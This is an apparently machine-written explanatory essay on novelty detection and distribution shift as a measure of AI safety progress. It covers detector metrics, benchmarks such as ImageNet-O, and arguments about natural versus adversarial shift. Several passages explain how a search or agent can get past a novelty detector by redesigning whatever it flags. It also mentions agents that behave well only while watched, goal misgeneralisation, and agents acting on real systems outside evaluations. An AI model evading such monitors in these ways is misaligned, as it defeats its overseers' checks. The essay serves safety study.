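# Natural and adversarial distribution shift as evidence of safety progress in novelty detection

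## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and scoring the detectors

Novelty detection is the task of recognising that an input differs from the examples a machine-learning system learned from. Researchers also call it out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, because statisticians treat the training examples as draws from a probability distribution and an unfamiliar input as a draw from a different one. Engineers want novelty detectors because learned systems tend to fail when the inputs they receive in use no longer resemble the training data. This difference is called distribution shift.

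Models often give no sign of such failures. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network they had trained to recognise handwritten digits, and it assigned its predicted digit an average probability of 91%. They warn that a medical model could likewise keep giving confident diagnoses in cases it should hand to a doctor. A detector flags unfamiliar cases so that the system can abstain, either by referring the case to a person or by falling back on a safe default.

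### The tank parable

A story about tanks brought the problem into the literature on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as their operators intend. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues tell it in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, their 2016 research agenda at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In their story, the US Army builds a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does so well on so little data that the researchers grow suspicious. They find that the photographs show every Soviet tank in sunshine and every American tank under cloud, and that the network has learned to sort pictures by brightness.

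Taylor and colleagues call this story a parable, and it almost certainly never happened. They took it from Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, who call it a legend and tell a different version, in which the army wants to know whether a tank is hiding in a wood and the sunny pictures are the ones with tanks. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, cites the same article but swaps the weather. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions that disagree on nearly every detail, including the decade and the kind of camera, and none can be traced to a primary source. The story most likely began with the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled suggesting at a talk in the early 1960s that a tank-finding network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have confirmed his suspicion. Taylor and colleagues also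 report a similar case that they heard from Tom Dietterich, in which a classifier in his own laboratory learned to sort bugs on microscope slides by the size of the bubbles in the slides, which varied with the day of preparation.

Whether or not the parable is true, it illustrates a logical problem. The rules "sort by type of tank" and "sort by brightness" both fit the training photographs perfectly, but they disagree about a Soviet tank under cloud, and nothing in the data favours either one. This is an inductive ambiguity, a case in which the training data fit several rules that disagree about a new input. Taylor and colleagues define inductive ambiguity identification as the problem of finding robust techniques that detect such cases automatically and query the user only when necessary. A system that queried the user about every input would be safe but useless.

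The idea is two years older than that agenda. Soares and Fallenstein raised it in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), also written at MIRI, under the shorter name "ambiguity identification". They were concerned about a system that learns what people value from labelled examples. Suppose the examples mark happy humans as good and needlessly suffering humans as bad. The simplest generalisation may be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good, and a powerful system might then build cheap animatronics that smile. They wanted a method for finding the dimensions along which a training set gives no information, so that the system could ask its operators about them.

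The following year, Soares added the difficulty that a training set leaves many dimensions open, most of which do not matter. He imagined a system that asks about wind patterns in its first week and differences in elevation in its second, and asks whether the human-shaped things need brains only long after the programmers have lost interest. Taylor and colleagues then settled on the longer name and widened the problem from human values to classification in general. They also tied it to what other researchers that year were calling robustness to distributional change, where one remedy is to detect novelty and then act conservatively. In the best-known formal approach, KWIK ("knows what it knows"), a learner answers only when every rule still consistent with the data gives the same answer.

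### Unusual inputs and open labels

Novelty and ambiguity are easy to confuse because they often occur together. In MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a talk, Jessica Taylor describes a cat classifier trained only on images of house cats and dogs. A picture of a wild cat is unlike any of those images, and it is also unclear from them whether wild cats count as cats.

The tank network shows that an input can be unfamiliar without its label being ambiguous, and vice versa. Suppose a picture shows an American tank on a cloudy day with a flock of birds across the frame. No training picture had birds in it, so a sensitive detector may well flag the image, even though both rules label it "American". For a Soviet tank on a cloudy day, the rules disagree, so the label is ambiguous. But the training set has many Soviet tanks and many cloudy skies, so a detector that measures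 distance from the training pictures may not flag the image. A detector that relies on the network's own confidence will do no better, because the brightness rule gives a confident "American".

Dreyfus and Dreyfus give a reason why a single network offers no warning of this. Networks that agree on every training case can respond completely differently to new inputs, depending on details such as their initial settings. Each network gives only its own answer, so its output doesn't show the other rules that fit the same training cases.

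A second distinction is whether the model or its designers lack the knowledge. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, open with Donald Rumsfeld's remark at a Pentagon briefing in February 2002 that there are things people know they do not know, and also things they do not know that they do not know. In machine learning, "unknown unknown" has a narrower meaning. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) defines a known unknown as an input on which a model errs with low confidence, and an unknown unknown as one on which it errs with high confidence, such as a picture of a white dog when the training data did not represent white dogs. That definition is relative to the model. Safety also depends on what people anticipate, so an unknown unknown will mean here a kind of failure that neither the system nor its designers anticipated. The cloudy Soviet tank is an unknown unknown in the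 narrow sense, but no longer in the wider sense, because designers now know the story.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A novelty detector consists of a scoring rule and a threshold. The rule scores how unfamiliar each input is, and the detector flags every input that scores above the threshold. A miss is a novel input that the detector does not flag, and a false alarm is a familiar input that it does flag. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

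The simplest scores reuse what a classifier already computes. An image classifier usually ends by assigning probabilities that sum to one across the classes it knows. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the largest of these probabilities to measure familiarity, with a lower maximum indicating a less familiar input. The score only has to rank inputs correctly, so it was still useful in their noise experiment, where noise got a maximum of 91% but real digits tended to get even higher values. It ranked a digit as more familiar than a noise image 90% of the time. Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training examples in the network's internal representation.

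To test a detector, researchers treat one dataset as familiar and another as novel, score inputs from both, and check how well the scores separate them. The usual metric is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random novel input scores as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, though many papers report it as a percentage.

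For example, suppose a detector scores four familiar inputs 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four novel inputs 4, 5, 7 and 8. There are sixteen pairs of one novel and one familiar input. The novel inputs at 7 and 8 outscore all four familiar ones, which gives eight correct pairs. Those at 4 and 5 outscore 1, 2 and 3 but not 6, which gives six more. Fourteen of the sixteen pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875.

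A deployed detector, however, has to work at one threshold:

| Threshold | Novel inputs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 4.5 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 3.5 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 2.5 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

With the threshold just above 6, the detector raises no false alarms and catches half of the novel inputs. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the share of novel inputs caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls. Here the curve stays at 0.5 until the false-alarm rate reaches 0.25 and is at 1 from there on, so the area is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.875 again.

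AUROC covers all thresholds, so papers often also report FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positive rate), which covers just one. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines it as the share of novel inputs that pass as familiar when the threshold lets 95% of familiar inputs through. The name confuses newcomers because the "positives" are the familiar inputs, so a "false positive" is a novel input that the detector misses. In the small example, the detector must let all four familiar inputs through to reach 95%, so the FPR95 is 50%.

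Neither figure accounts for how rare novel inputs are, and Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is a poor measure when one group greatly outnumbers the other. Suppose one input in a thousand is novel, and a detector catches 90% of novel inputs with a 5% false alarm rate. Out of 100,000 inputs, it will flag 90 novel ones and 4,995 familiar ones. About 98% of the flags will be false alarms, and whoever reviews them may well stop looking.

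### Who chooses the novel inputs

A detector's AUROC can vary widely with the novel set the tester picks. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the same scoring rule throughout, but their digit network scored 96 when the novel set was Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and 85 when it was notMNIST, a collection of typeface characters. A language model that labelled parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* text scored 80 against tweets and 61 against weblogs, which are closer in style to newswire.

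Benchmark designers have responded by sorting novel sets by difficulty into "near" sets, which resemble the familiar data in content, and "far" sets, which do not. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, use eight novel sets for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They add an "extreme" group, which includes handwritten digits, and a "synthetic" group, which imitates faults such as sensor failures. The sorting helps, but the labels do not always predict the score. In *AOE* (2026), the Hendrycks and Gimpel baseline scores 88.0 on near sets and 90.7 on far sets when the familiar data are CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes. With CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the near score is higher, at 80.3 compared with 77.8 for far sets.

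Averaging over several sets hides this variation and can hide which detector is better. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) compares detectors on two near sets for ImageNet. The baseline scores 68.9 on the first and 78.1 on the second, for a reported average of 73.5. A detector that uses distance to the nearest training examples scores 66.0 and 82.3. The baseline is better on the first set and worse on the second, but the averages differ by less than a point. The baseline's average FPR95 in the same table is 82%, so although it ranks almost three pairs in four correctly, it still misses about four novel inputs in five at the usual setting.

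Testers sometimes mistakenly treat a class from the training data as novel. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a test on scanned documents in which a detector scored 0.326, far below chance. The supposedly novel class, memos, was among the classes the model had trained on. The detector correctly ranked the memos as very familiar and was scored as wrong for doing so.

A detector's performance also depends on the network it runs on. Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 detectors on 56 networks that shared an architecture and training images but differed in training recipe. Average AUROC rose with classification accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the standard recipe, then fell slightly as newer recipes pushed accuracy higher. This undercuts the common assumption that a better classifier automatically brings better novelty detection.

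These tests are also limited in ways that better curation of image sets would not fix. Krumpl and colleagues, like most of the field, count an input as novel when its class is absent from the training labels. The cloudy Soviet tank is therefore not novel, because "Soviet" is one of the labels. The novel sets are assembled beforehand and do not change in response to the detector, whereas Taylor and colleagues imagine the Soviets learning that the tank classifier is in use and disguising their tanks to look American. Unfamiliar inputs can come from someone searching for a system's mistakes, from the system's own actions, or from ordinary changes in the world. Researchers report steady advances on fixed benchmarks, but what do rising scores on them show about safety?

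## Shift that occurs naturally, shift an agent causes, and shift produced by selection

Whether better novelty detection is evidence of safety progress depends partly on where the unfamiliar inputs come from, which the usual terms for distribution shift don't distinguish. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) sorts shift by what changes. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for any given input stays the same. In label shift, some labels become more or less common, as when a model trained to spot pneumonia on summer X-rays is used on winter patients. The remaining category is inputs that share no content with the training data. Under this scheme, snow on a road and a spammer's new wording can both count as covariate shift.

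One can instead sort shifts by cause, by asking what the inputs depend on. Let P be the distribution of training inputs, Q the distribution of inputs in use, and f the system. Shift means that Q differs from P.

In natural shift, the input distribution Q does not depend on the system f, so replacing f would not change the inputs. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a crash-prediction algorithm that is trained on summer driving and then used on snowy roads. The roads would be snowy whichever algorithm the car used. People sometimes call such shift benign, but the word describes only its cause, and driving on icy roads can still be fatal.

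In self-caused shift, the system's outputs change the inputs it receives next. This can be written as Qₜ₊₁ = G(Qₜ, f), where t is the time step and G describes how the world responds. Krueger and colleagues point out that such shift can be beneficial. For example, a good collision alarm changes its own data by making drivers brake, which prevents the crashes it predicts.

In selected shift, a search or an opponent picks inputs from a pool by some criterion. Let B be the distribution of the pool and c(x) the score of input x under that criterion. If the search keeps only inputs that score at least k, Q(x) is proportional to B(x) where c(x) ≥ k and is zero elsewhere. Adversarial shift is the special case in which c measures the system's failure, for example with c(x) = 1 if f gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. A tester who keeps only the photographs that a classifier gets wrong produces adversarial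 shift, even if every photograph is ordinary.

### The disguised tanks

A shift can have more than one cause, as when the Soviets repaint their tanks to fool the army's classifier. Taylor and colleagues give this as an example of data that depend on the system's behaviour. The shift is self-caused because the Soviets repaint in response to the classifier, and it is adversarial because they choose paint that makes the classifier misidentify the tanks. Taylor and colleagues compare the case with spam, where senders already change their messages in response to how the filters work.

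They add that statistical guarantees no longer hold in such cases, because they assume that the test data resemble the training data. Natural shift violates the same assumption but is easier to repair. An engineer whose system fails in snow can retrain it on snowy photographs, and the snow will not change in response. But retraining on disguised tanks gives the Soviets a reason to change the disguise, so the error rate on last year's disguises is weak evidence of the error rate on next year's.

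### A recommender that changes its users

A system can also shift its own inputs without an adversary, and it may score better as a result. Krueger and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own predictions or behaviour.

The main example is a news recommender whose operators judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its accuracy by predicting better, but also by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to guess or by changing the tastes of those who stay so that they are easier to predict. Most operators would regard the last two as cheating, but they cannot tell from the accuracy figure alone how the recommender improved.

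In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, and it is hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually shows the behaviour. An incentive can be present but hidden because the training method responds only to immediate error, so gains from changing the users arrive too late to affect what the system learns. Designers may not know they are relying on this, and a seemingly harmless change to the training method could reveal the incentive even though the objective stays the same.

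The change they studied was meta-learning, in which an outer loop of optimisation adjusts the training of the learners inside it. Most of their experiments use population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly perturbs settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still responds only to immediate error, but the outer loop selects learners by results that include the effects of their earlier behaviour.

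They built two tests simple enough that a learner would be expected to pursue any incentive revealed in training. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers with mean zero, and its loss is the squared error. The intended solution is to predict zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other has zero variance in the next round. Guessing just over 0.5 instead of 0 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the next round's error, so the trick lowers total error over time if that variance is greater than 0.25.

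The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point in the next round. An agent that always defects therefore gets −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the agents to value only the current reward, so an agent passes the test by defecting. Cooperation represents any sacrifice an agent makes now to improve its situation later.

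Without an outer loop, the ordinary learners passed both tests almost every time. With population-based training, large populations often failed, and short intervals made failure more likely. This is partly because the outer loop selects over a longer period than the learners do, but that cannot explain the failures that occurred when the interval was a single round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also exploits a correlation, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too and is collecting the reward for it.

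Two control experiments support this account. With a different outer loop, which optimised the total reward over each interval, cooperation appeared only when intervals were longer than one round. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, had no outer loop and gave no weight to future rewards, yet it ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs from a specially chosen starting point. Without that starting point, it always learned to defect.

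The proposed remedy is context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes a sacrifice, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit, so the outer loop is less likely to favour sacrifice. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without meta-learning, except in small populations with short intervals, where up to 20% of behaviour was still cooperative.

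They then simulated the recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the program draws a user, with loyal types more likely to be drawn. The recommender puts one article at the top, and the user clicks according to their interests. That user type's loyalty then rises or falls in proportion to its interest in the top article, and its interest in the article's topic always grows. Changes in loyalty alter the mix of inputs, and changes in interest alter the correct prediction for the same user.

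With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but the user base and the users' interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The user base typically shrank to a single type after a few hundred steps. Compared with the baseline at equal accuracy, population-based training produced less shift below 60% accuracy and more above it. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong learners pick up the incentive. Context swapping did not help in the recommender.

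The researchers built the shift into the simulation, which they call an extremely crude representation of reality, so the simulation does not show how much real recommenders change their readers. The results also hold only if the user types start out roughly equally common and loyalty changes faster than interests. The firmer finding is that changing the training method, without changing the objective, was enough to make learners exploit their influence on their own inputs.

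Self-caused shift of this kind is hard for a novelty detector to detect. All ten user types are present from the first step, so each remaining user is still familiar after the other nine types have gone. When a type's interests change, the correct answer changes for the same input. A detector that scores one input at a time has nothing to flag in either case.

Krueger and colleagues cite a medical example with the same structure from Caruana et al. (2015). A model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were at lower risk, because doctors had been treating them more aggressively. If doctors relied on the prediction and treated these patients less aggressively, their risk would rise even though their records would look just like those in the training data.

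In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under test had acted on real systems outside their evaluations. This was self-caused shift, because the agents' actions produced the situations they then had to handle.

### Selection without an opponent

Inputs can also become extreme as a side effect of a system's search for something else. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) describes a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. He argues that the system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and that the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of them. He compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

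*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* objects that this claim is not obviously true. It is likely to hold if the system maximises one of the k variables and drives it to values that would not arise naturally, but it may not hold if the k variables only need to take plausible values. However, a system with a modest goal may still behave in extreme ways. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system instructed to make only 1,000 paperclips, which then uses every resource it has to make sure it really made 1,000. How hard the system searches seems to matter, as well as how ambitious its target is.

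Taylor and colleagues quote Russell's sentence and apply it to learned concepts. Suppose designers show a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and then ask it to make screwdrivers. It may make extremely small ones if they are cheaper and easier to produce. In the notation above, the pool consists of objects that the system classifies as screwdrivers, and the criterion is cheapness. The search ends up where the classifier is least reliable, even though nobody is trying to fool it, because the training examples include few such edge cases, whether labeled as screwdrivers or as other objects.

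This motivates what Taylor and colleagues call conservative concepts, which leave out highly atypical examples and edge cases. It is hard to decide how much to leave out. *Conservative concept*, an explanatory article, illustrates this with a rule whose positive examples are 3, 5, 13 and 19. "All odd numbers" is simple and fits, but also includes −1 and 9 to the power of 999. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" is nearly as simple and much narrower, and "all primes between 3 and 19" is narrower still. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is the narrowest, but it accepts nothing new. A screwdriver concept that narrow would accept only the 10,000 originals, so the system could not make any more.

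With a conservative concept, designers do not need to think of every danger in advance. *Conservative concept* considers a system that must make a burrito safe to eat. If it learns the simplest rule that separates burritos from other things, nothing in its training leads it to exclude poisoned burritos unless one was among the negative examples. A negative example containing botulinum toxin may not teach it to avoid ricin, and one containing ricin may not teach it to avoid radioactive iodine. A narrow concept built around five good burritos might exclude all three. But the concept has to cover the burrito itself, not just its picture, because a poisoned burrito can look identical to a safe one. Any detector that works on images alone has the same problem.

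A conservative concept is close to a classifier with a novelty detector attached, since it accepts an object only if the object is both positive and familiar. Taylor and colleagues suggest that good anomaly detection could help build one. They also suggest defining the concept as the set of cases that an ambiguity identifier considers unambiguously positive. *Conservative concept* also raises the problem that a powerful search for the best option among everything the concept accepts is likely to find any loophole in it, and more so as the search tries more candidates.

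### Natural photographs selected for failure

Selection varies in strength, and some tests fall between an ordinary benchmark and an attack. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced two test sets of unmodified photographs that ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, handled badly.

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A by downloading photographs of 200 ImageNet classes from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and deleting those that ResNet-50 classified correctly. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 survived this filter. A second filter, which limited how often any one misclassification could appear, left 1,452, and they chose 80 of these by hand. The full dataset has 7,500 images, and the researchers estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, classified about 2% correctly,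 although ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on standard photographs of the same classes.

ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 images, applies the same idea to novelty detection. Hendrycks and colleagues took a larger collection, removed the thousand classes of ordinary ImageNet, and kept images that ResNet-50 assigned to one of those classes with high confidence. Their detector was the Hendrycks and Gimpel baseline, which treats low confidence as a sign of novelty, so they were collecting images that it would miss.

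The metric is AUPR (area under the precision-recall curve), which summarises how many flags are correct as the detector catches more novel inputs. Chance on this test is 16.67%, the share of novel images. ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, and a vision transformer, a larger network of a different design, scored 24.8%. None of the three other detection methods tested helped much.

Other researchers classify these sets by what the images are like. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift natural if the test uses only unmodified images. They therefore count ImageNet-A as natural, but in a separate subcategory, adversarially filtered shift. Mohseni and colleagues list ImageNet-A under covariate shift and ImageNet-O under out-of-distribution detection, and reserve "adversarial error" for mistakes on inputs that someone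 has altered. Classified by cause, both sets are examples of shift produced by selection, although their images are unaltered.

However, the images were selected only once, against ResNet-50. Later networks are tested on the same images, whatever their own weaknesses. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models on many kinds of shift and found that this makes a large difference. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. On datasets without such filtering, the initial drop was smaller, but later models closed the gap slowly.

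They describe a similar case in language, a commonsense test called SWAG, whose designers also filtered it against existing models. The best model scored 59% at publication, against 85% for a human expert, and a new model called BERT reached 86% two months later. Hendrycks and colleagues' images did fool networks they had not used in the filtering, which suggests that networks of the time shared weaknesses. But a high score on ImageNet-A shows only that a network has overcome ResNet-50's mistakes, and a new search might still find many mistakes of its own.

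A stricter test repeats the selection for every model. In one such test, Taori and colleagues take a frame from a video and score each classifier on the frame it handles worst among only about twenty nearby. Models trained on adversarial perturbations, small deliberate changes to the pixels, did better on these frames than their ordinary accuracy predicted, by an average of 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on another. That training also lowers ordinary accuracy, so comparable models without it still tended to score higher on the worst frames.

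The same robustness to attacks had almost no correlation (−0.05) with performance on ImageNetV2, a fresh collection of ordinary test photographs. Robustness to artificial noise and blur had only a weak correlation, at 0.24. These results are for classifiers from 2020, not novelty detectors. They suggest that gains against one kind of shift may carry over to a similar kind but not to a very different one.

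### Searches that ignore the detector and searches that target it

How selection affects a novelty detector depends heavily on whether the selection criterion takes the detector into account. Let s(x) be the detector's unfamiliarity score and τ its threshold. A search that ignores the detector ranks inputs by c(x) alone. The search for cheap screwdrivers is of this kind, and it may even make novelty easier to detect, because an extremely tiny screwdriver looks unlike any in the training data. A search that targets the detector considers only the inputs it lets through, those with s(x) ≤ τ. This is an adaptive attack. ImageNet-O was produced by a one-off search of this kind, using existing photographs and one fixed detector.

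The tank story shows the difference. Suppose the Soviets know about the classifier but not about the novelty detector the army has added. They will choose any paint that makes the classifier output "American", and a strange pattern may well set off the detector. If they know about both, they will discard every pattern the detector flags and keep looking.

A search can target a detector even if nobody intends it to. Suppose the designers of the screwdriver system add a novelty detector, and the system redesigns any object the detector flags until one passes. The system is then searching for the cheapest object the detector accepts, which may be a tiny screwdriver that the detector misses. If the first flag instead stopped the search and called in a person, the same detector would not influence which objects the system tried.

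## The view that natural-shift benchmarks measure safety progress

Many safety researchers treat novelty detection as one of their core problems. Some propose tracking progress on it with ordinary test sets, such as collections of unfamiliar photographs, though these may seem an odd way to measure safety if a system can get past its own detector by redesigning whatever the detector flags.

No single author states the resulting view in full, and it has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version holds that a detector must handle natural shift before anyone can trust it with anything harder, so better scores remove an obstacle. The stronger version holds that a detector that improves on natural shift will usually also improve on shift that an agent causes or a search selects.

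### Novelty detection as a safety problem

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) made an influential early case for treating distributional change as a safety problem. They listed robustness to it among five research problems concerning accidents, meaning unintended harm from poor design, and treated attacks on machine-learning systems as a separate topic. A cleaning robot trained on factory floors might use the same harsh materials in an office, or wash the office pet with soap because it had never seen a pet. They worry most about silent errors, such as a wrong diagnosis given so confidently that nobody checks it.

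Proponents of this view want a model that often performs well on unfamiliar data and knows when it is performing badly, so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. Novelty detection serves the second aim, which can be easier to meet than the first. A model may be unable to answer accurately on data that look nothing like its training set, but to be safe it only needs to estimate that its error rate is high.

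In their proposed natural-shift experiment, researchers would train a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and then test it on noisy and accented speech. Poor transcriptions would be acceptable as long as the system's stated confidence matched how often it was right. If one method could estimate its own performance on new data across many tasks, including speech, sentiment analysis and vision, that "would inspire confidence in the reliability of that methodology for handling novel inputs". This is the closest any of these researchers comes to stating the view, and it relies on consistency across many tasks, not a high score in one.

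Taylor and colleagues, who linked this problem to inductive ambiguity identification in their MIRI agenda, draw its boundary slightly differently. Amodei and colleagues treat a shortage of feedback about the objective as a separate problem, while Taylor and colleagues count it as ambiguity but add that "the underlying technical challenge is the same". MIRI was concerned with systems far more capable than those of 2016, so the remark suggests that work on speech recognisers and cleaning robots could also help with the more capable systems.

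The remark is about the problem, though, not about how to measure progress on it. Taylor and colleagues want guarantees that a system will make zero significant mistakes after a certain period, which an average over a test set can't provide. They also regard a method as unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system never discovering some fact or strategy. A detector that works only until a system learns how to avoid it is such a method.

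Dan Hendrycks, who helped create both the baseline detector and ImageNet-O, has argued at greater length that novelty detection is safety research. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) call it anomaly detection in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* and place it under monitoring, one of four problem areas. They compare future AI operators to the staff of nuclear power plants and air traffic control, who need early warning of hazards and few false alarms. They also expect detectors to catch misuse, because people misusing a system have reason to try strategies its operators have not seen.

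In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) extend the case to existential risks, which could permanently curtail humanity's potential. They suggest that detectors could eventually notice AI systems that deceive their operators, exploit flaws in their objectives or develop unexpected goals. Detection would be one layer of protection among several, and a detector's warning could trigger a fail-safe.

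### Ordinary novelty as a minimum requirement

The simplest argument for the view is that a detector that fails on ordinary novelty will not do better on novelty that someone has chosen. Let N be a set of natural novel inputs, let A be the set of inputs an opponent can use, and let m(x) be 1 if the detector misses input x and 0 if it catches it. If A contains all of N, then

max m(x) over A ≥ average m(x) over N.

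If the detector misses even one input in N, an opponent can use that input, so a poor score on natural shift proves the detector is weak against that opponent.

The argument holds only if the opponent has access to the natural inputs, which is not always true. The Soviets in the tank parable can repaint their tanks but cannot make it snow, so a detector trained on samples of camouflage paint might catch every disguise and still fail in snow. The opponent must also be trying to find the detector's misses, and the search for cheap screwdrivers was not aimed at finding them.

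A low miss rate on a benchmark does not guarantee a low miss rate against an opponent. A detector that misses one benchmark input in a thousand still leaves the opponent something to find, and the opponent may find worse failures outside the benchmark. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that defences can be useful without being perfect. Removing vulnerabilities means attacks need more resources, which makes them less likely and less potent, and they think the same strategy could help against powerful AI optimisers.

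A lower miss rate on natural novel inputs clearly helps against an opponent who tries such inputs at random. If the detector misses 1% of them, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one miss, compared with about 10% if it misses 0.1%. But a competent opponent would learn from each failed attempt instead of picking inputs at random, and might need about as many attempts against the detector with the lower miss rate as against the other. We can't tell from the benchmark score whether this is so.

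The stronger version of the view requires ordinary misses and the misses a search would find to share a cause, so that fixing the first also fixes the second. One candidate comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who say that the central difficulty is learning internal representations that work for anomalies the network has never seen. They cite as a symptom that detectors for large images still could not reliably flag random noise. If poor representations cause both kinds of miss, better ones should reduce both. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that research on adversarial robustness and on rare events might be unified, on the grounds that systems built to withstand the worst case may also withstand unusual events that occur by chance. The view also requires the reverse, that systems which handle chance events better will withstand the worst case better.

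### Harm without an opponent

The argument from accidents is that natural shift matters in itself, whether or not it is evidence about attacks. Plaut's 2026 research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, gives a general version. Developers presumably would not deploy a system they had seen do bad things in training. So if it does bad things in use, the cause is probably a difference between the two environments, and the failure is one of misgeneralisation.

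Several of his examples involve ordinary change. Networks trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from one hospital did worse on X-rays from others. US investigators found that a self-driving car hit a pedestrian partly because it could not identify someone crossing outside a crosswalk. Hendrycks and colleagues add stop signs that are tilted, partly hidden, printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Nobody designed these cases to fool a machine, and a detector that caught more of them would prevent harm.

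But a shift is not natural just because no opponent caused it. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to odd market conditions and to one another, and a trillion dollars of stock value vanished within minutes. The systems' own trades produced the conditions they then handled badly. The accident argument covers such self-caused shifts too, but a fixed set of novel inputs does not represent them. Hendrycks and colleagues seem aware of this gap, since they ask for test environments in which a system's outputs feed back into its surroundings.

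Plaut lists exceptions to his own argument, which are failures that novelty detection would do little about. Some also occurred in training, where developers either overlooked them because they were rare or judged them acceptable. Others arise when several agents interact, even though each behaves safely by itself.

He also uses "shift" very broadly. He counts jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training, as "adversarial distribution shift", which he distinguishes from the "natural" kind. He even counts the change from supervised to unsupervised conditions as a shift, as when an agent behaves well only while people are watching. This broad usage may be useful for thinking about alignment, but it weakens the link to benchmarks. The sign that nobody is watching could be a small detail in an otherwise familiar input, and good scores on photographs of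 unknown objects give little reason to expect a detector to notice it.

The more alarming cases involve goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) presents this as a route to catastrophic risk and includes examples in which the agents themselves cause the shift. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) called the empirical evidence for it weak, even though distribution shift is very common. One difficulty for the argument is that a system's skills often fail along with its goals, and such a system is unlikely to be deployed. Three years later, Plaut still knew of demonstrations only in video games, although *Goal Misgeneralization* also applies the idea to few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from a few examples. The accident argument is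 therefore well supported for misread X-rays but much less so for agents that competently pursue the wrong goal.

### Detectors trained into the agent

In the examples of disguised tanks and redesigned screwdrivers, something is working against the detector. Plaut argues that this need not be the case if the agent learns during training to recognise unfamiliar situations and ask for help.

Plaut rejects three alternatives to having an agent ask for help when it is uncertain. Training cannot cover every situation, partly because the world keeps changing. A system also cannot always generalise correctly, because the right answer may not be in its data. If a robot learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface, its training data doesn't show whether breaking a vase is good, bad or neutral. Constant human supervision would be too slow and need too many people, and an AI supervisor could misgeneralise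 too. If agents asked for help only when uncertain, one person could supervise many of them, provided that they acted cautiously until help arrived. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), which Plaut co-wrote, tried this approach in a video game.

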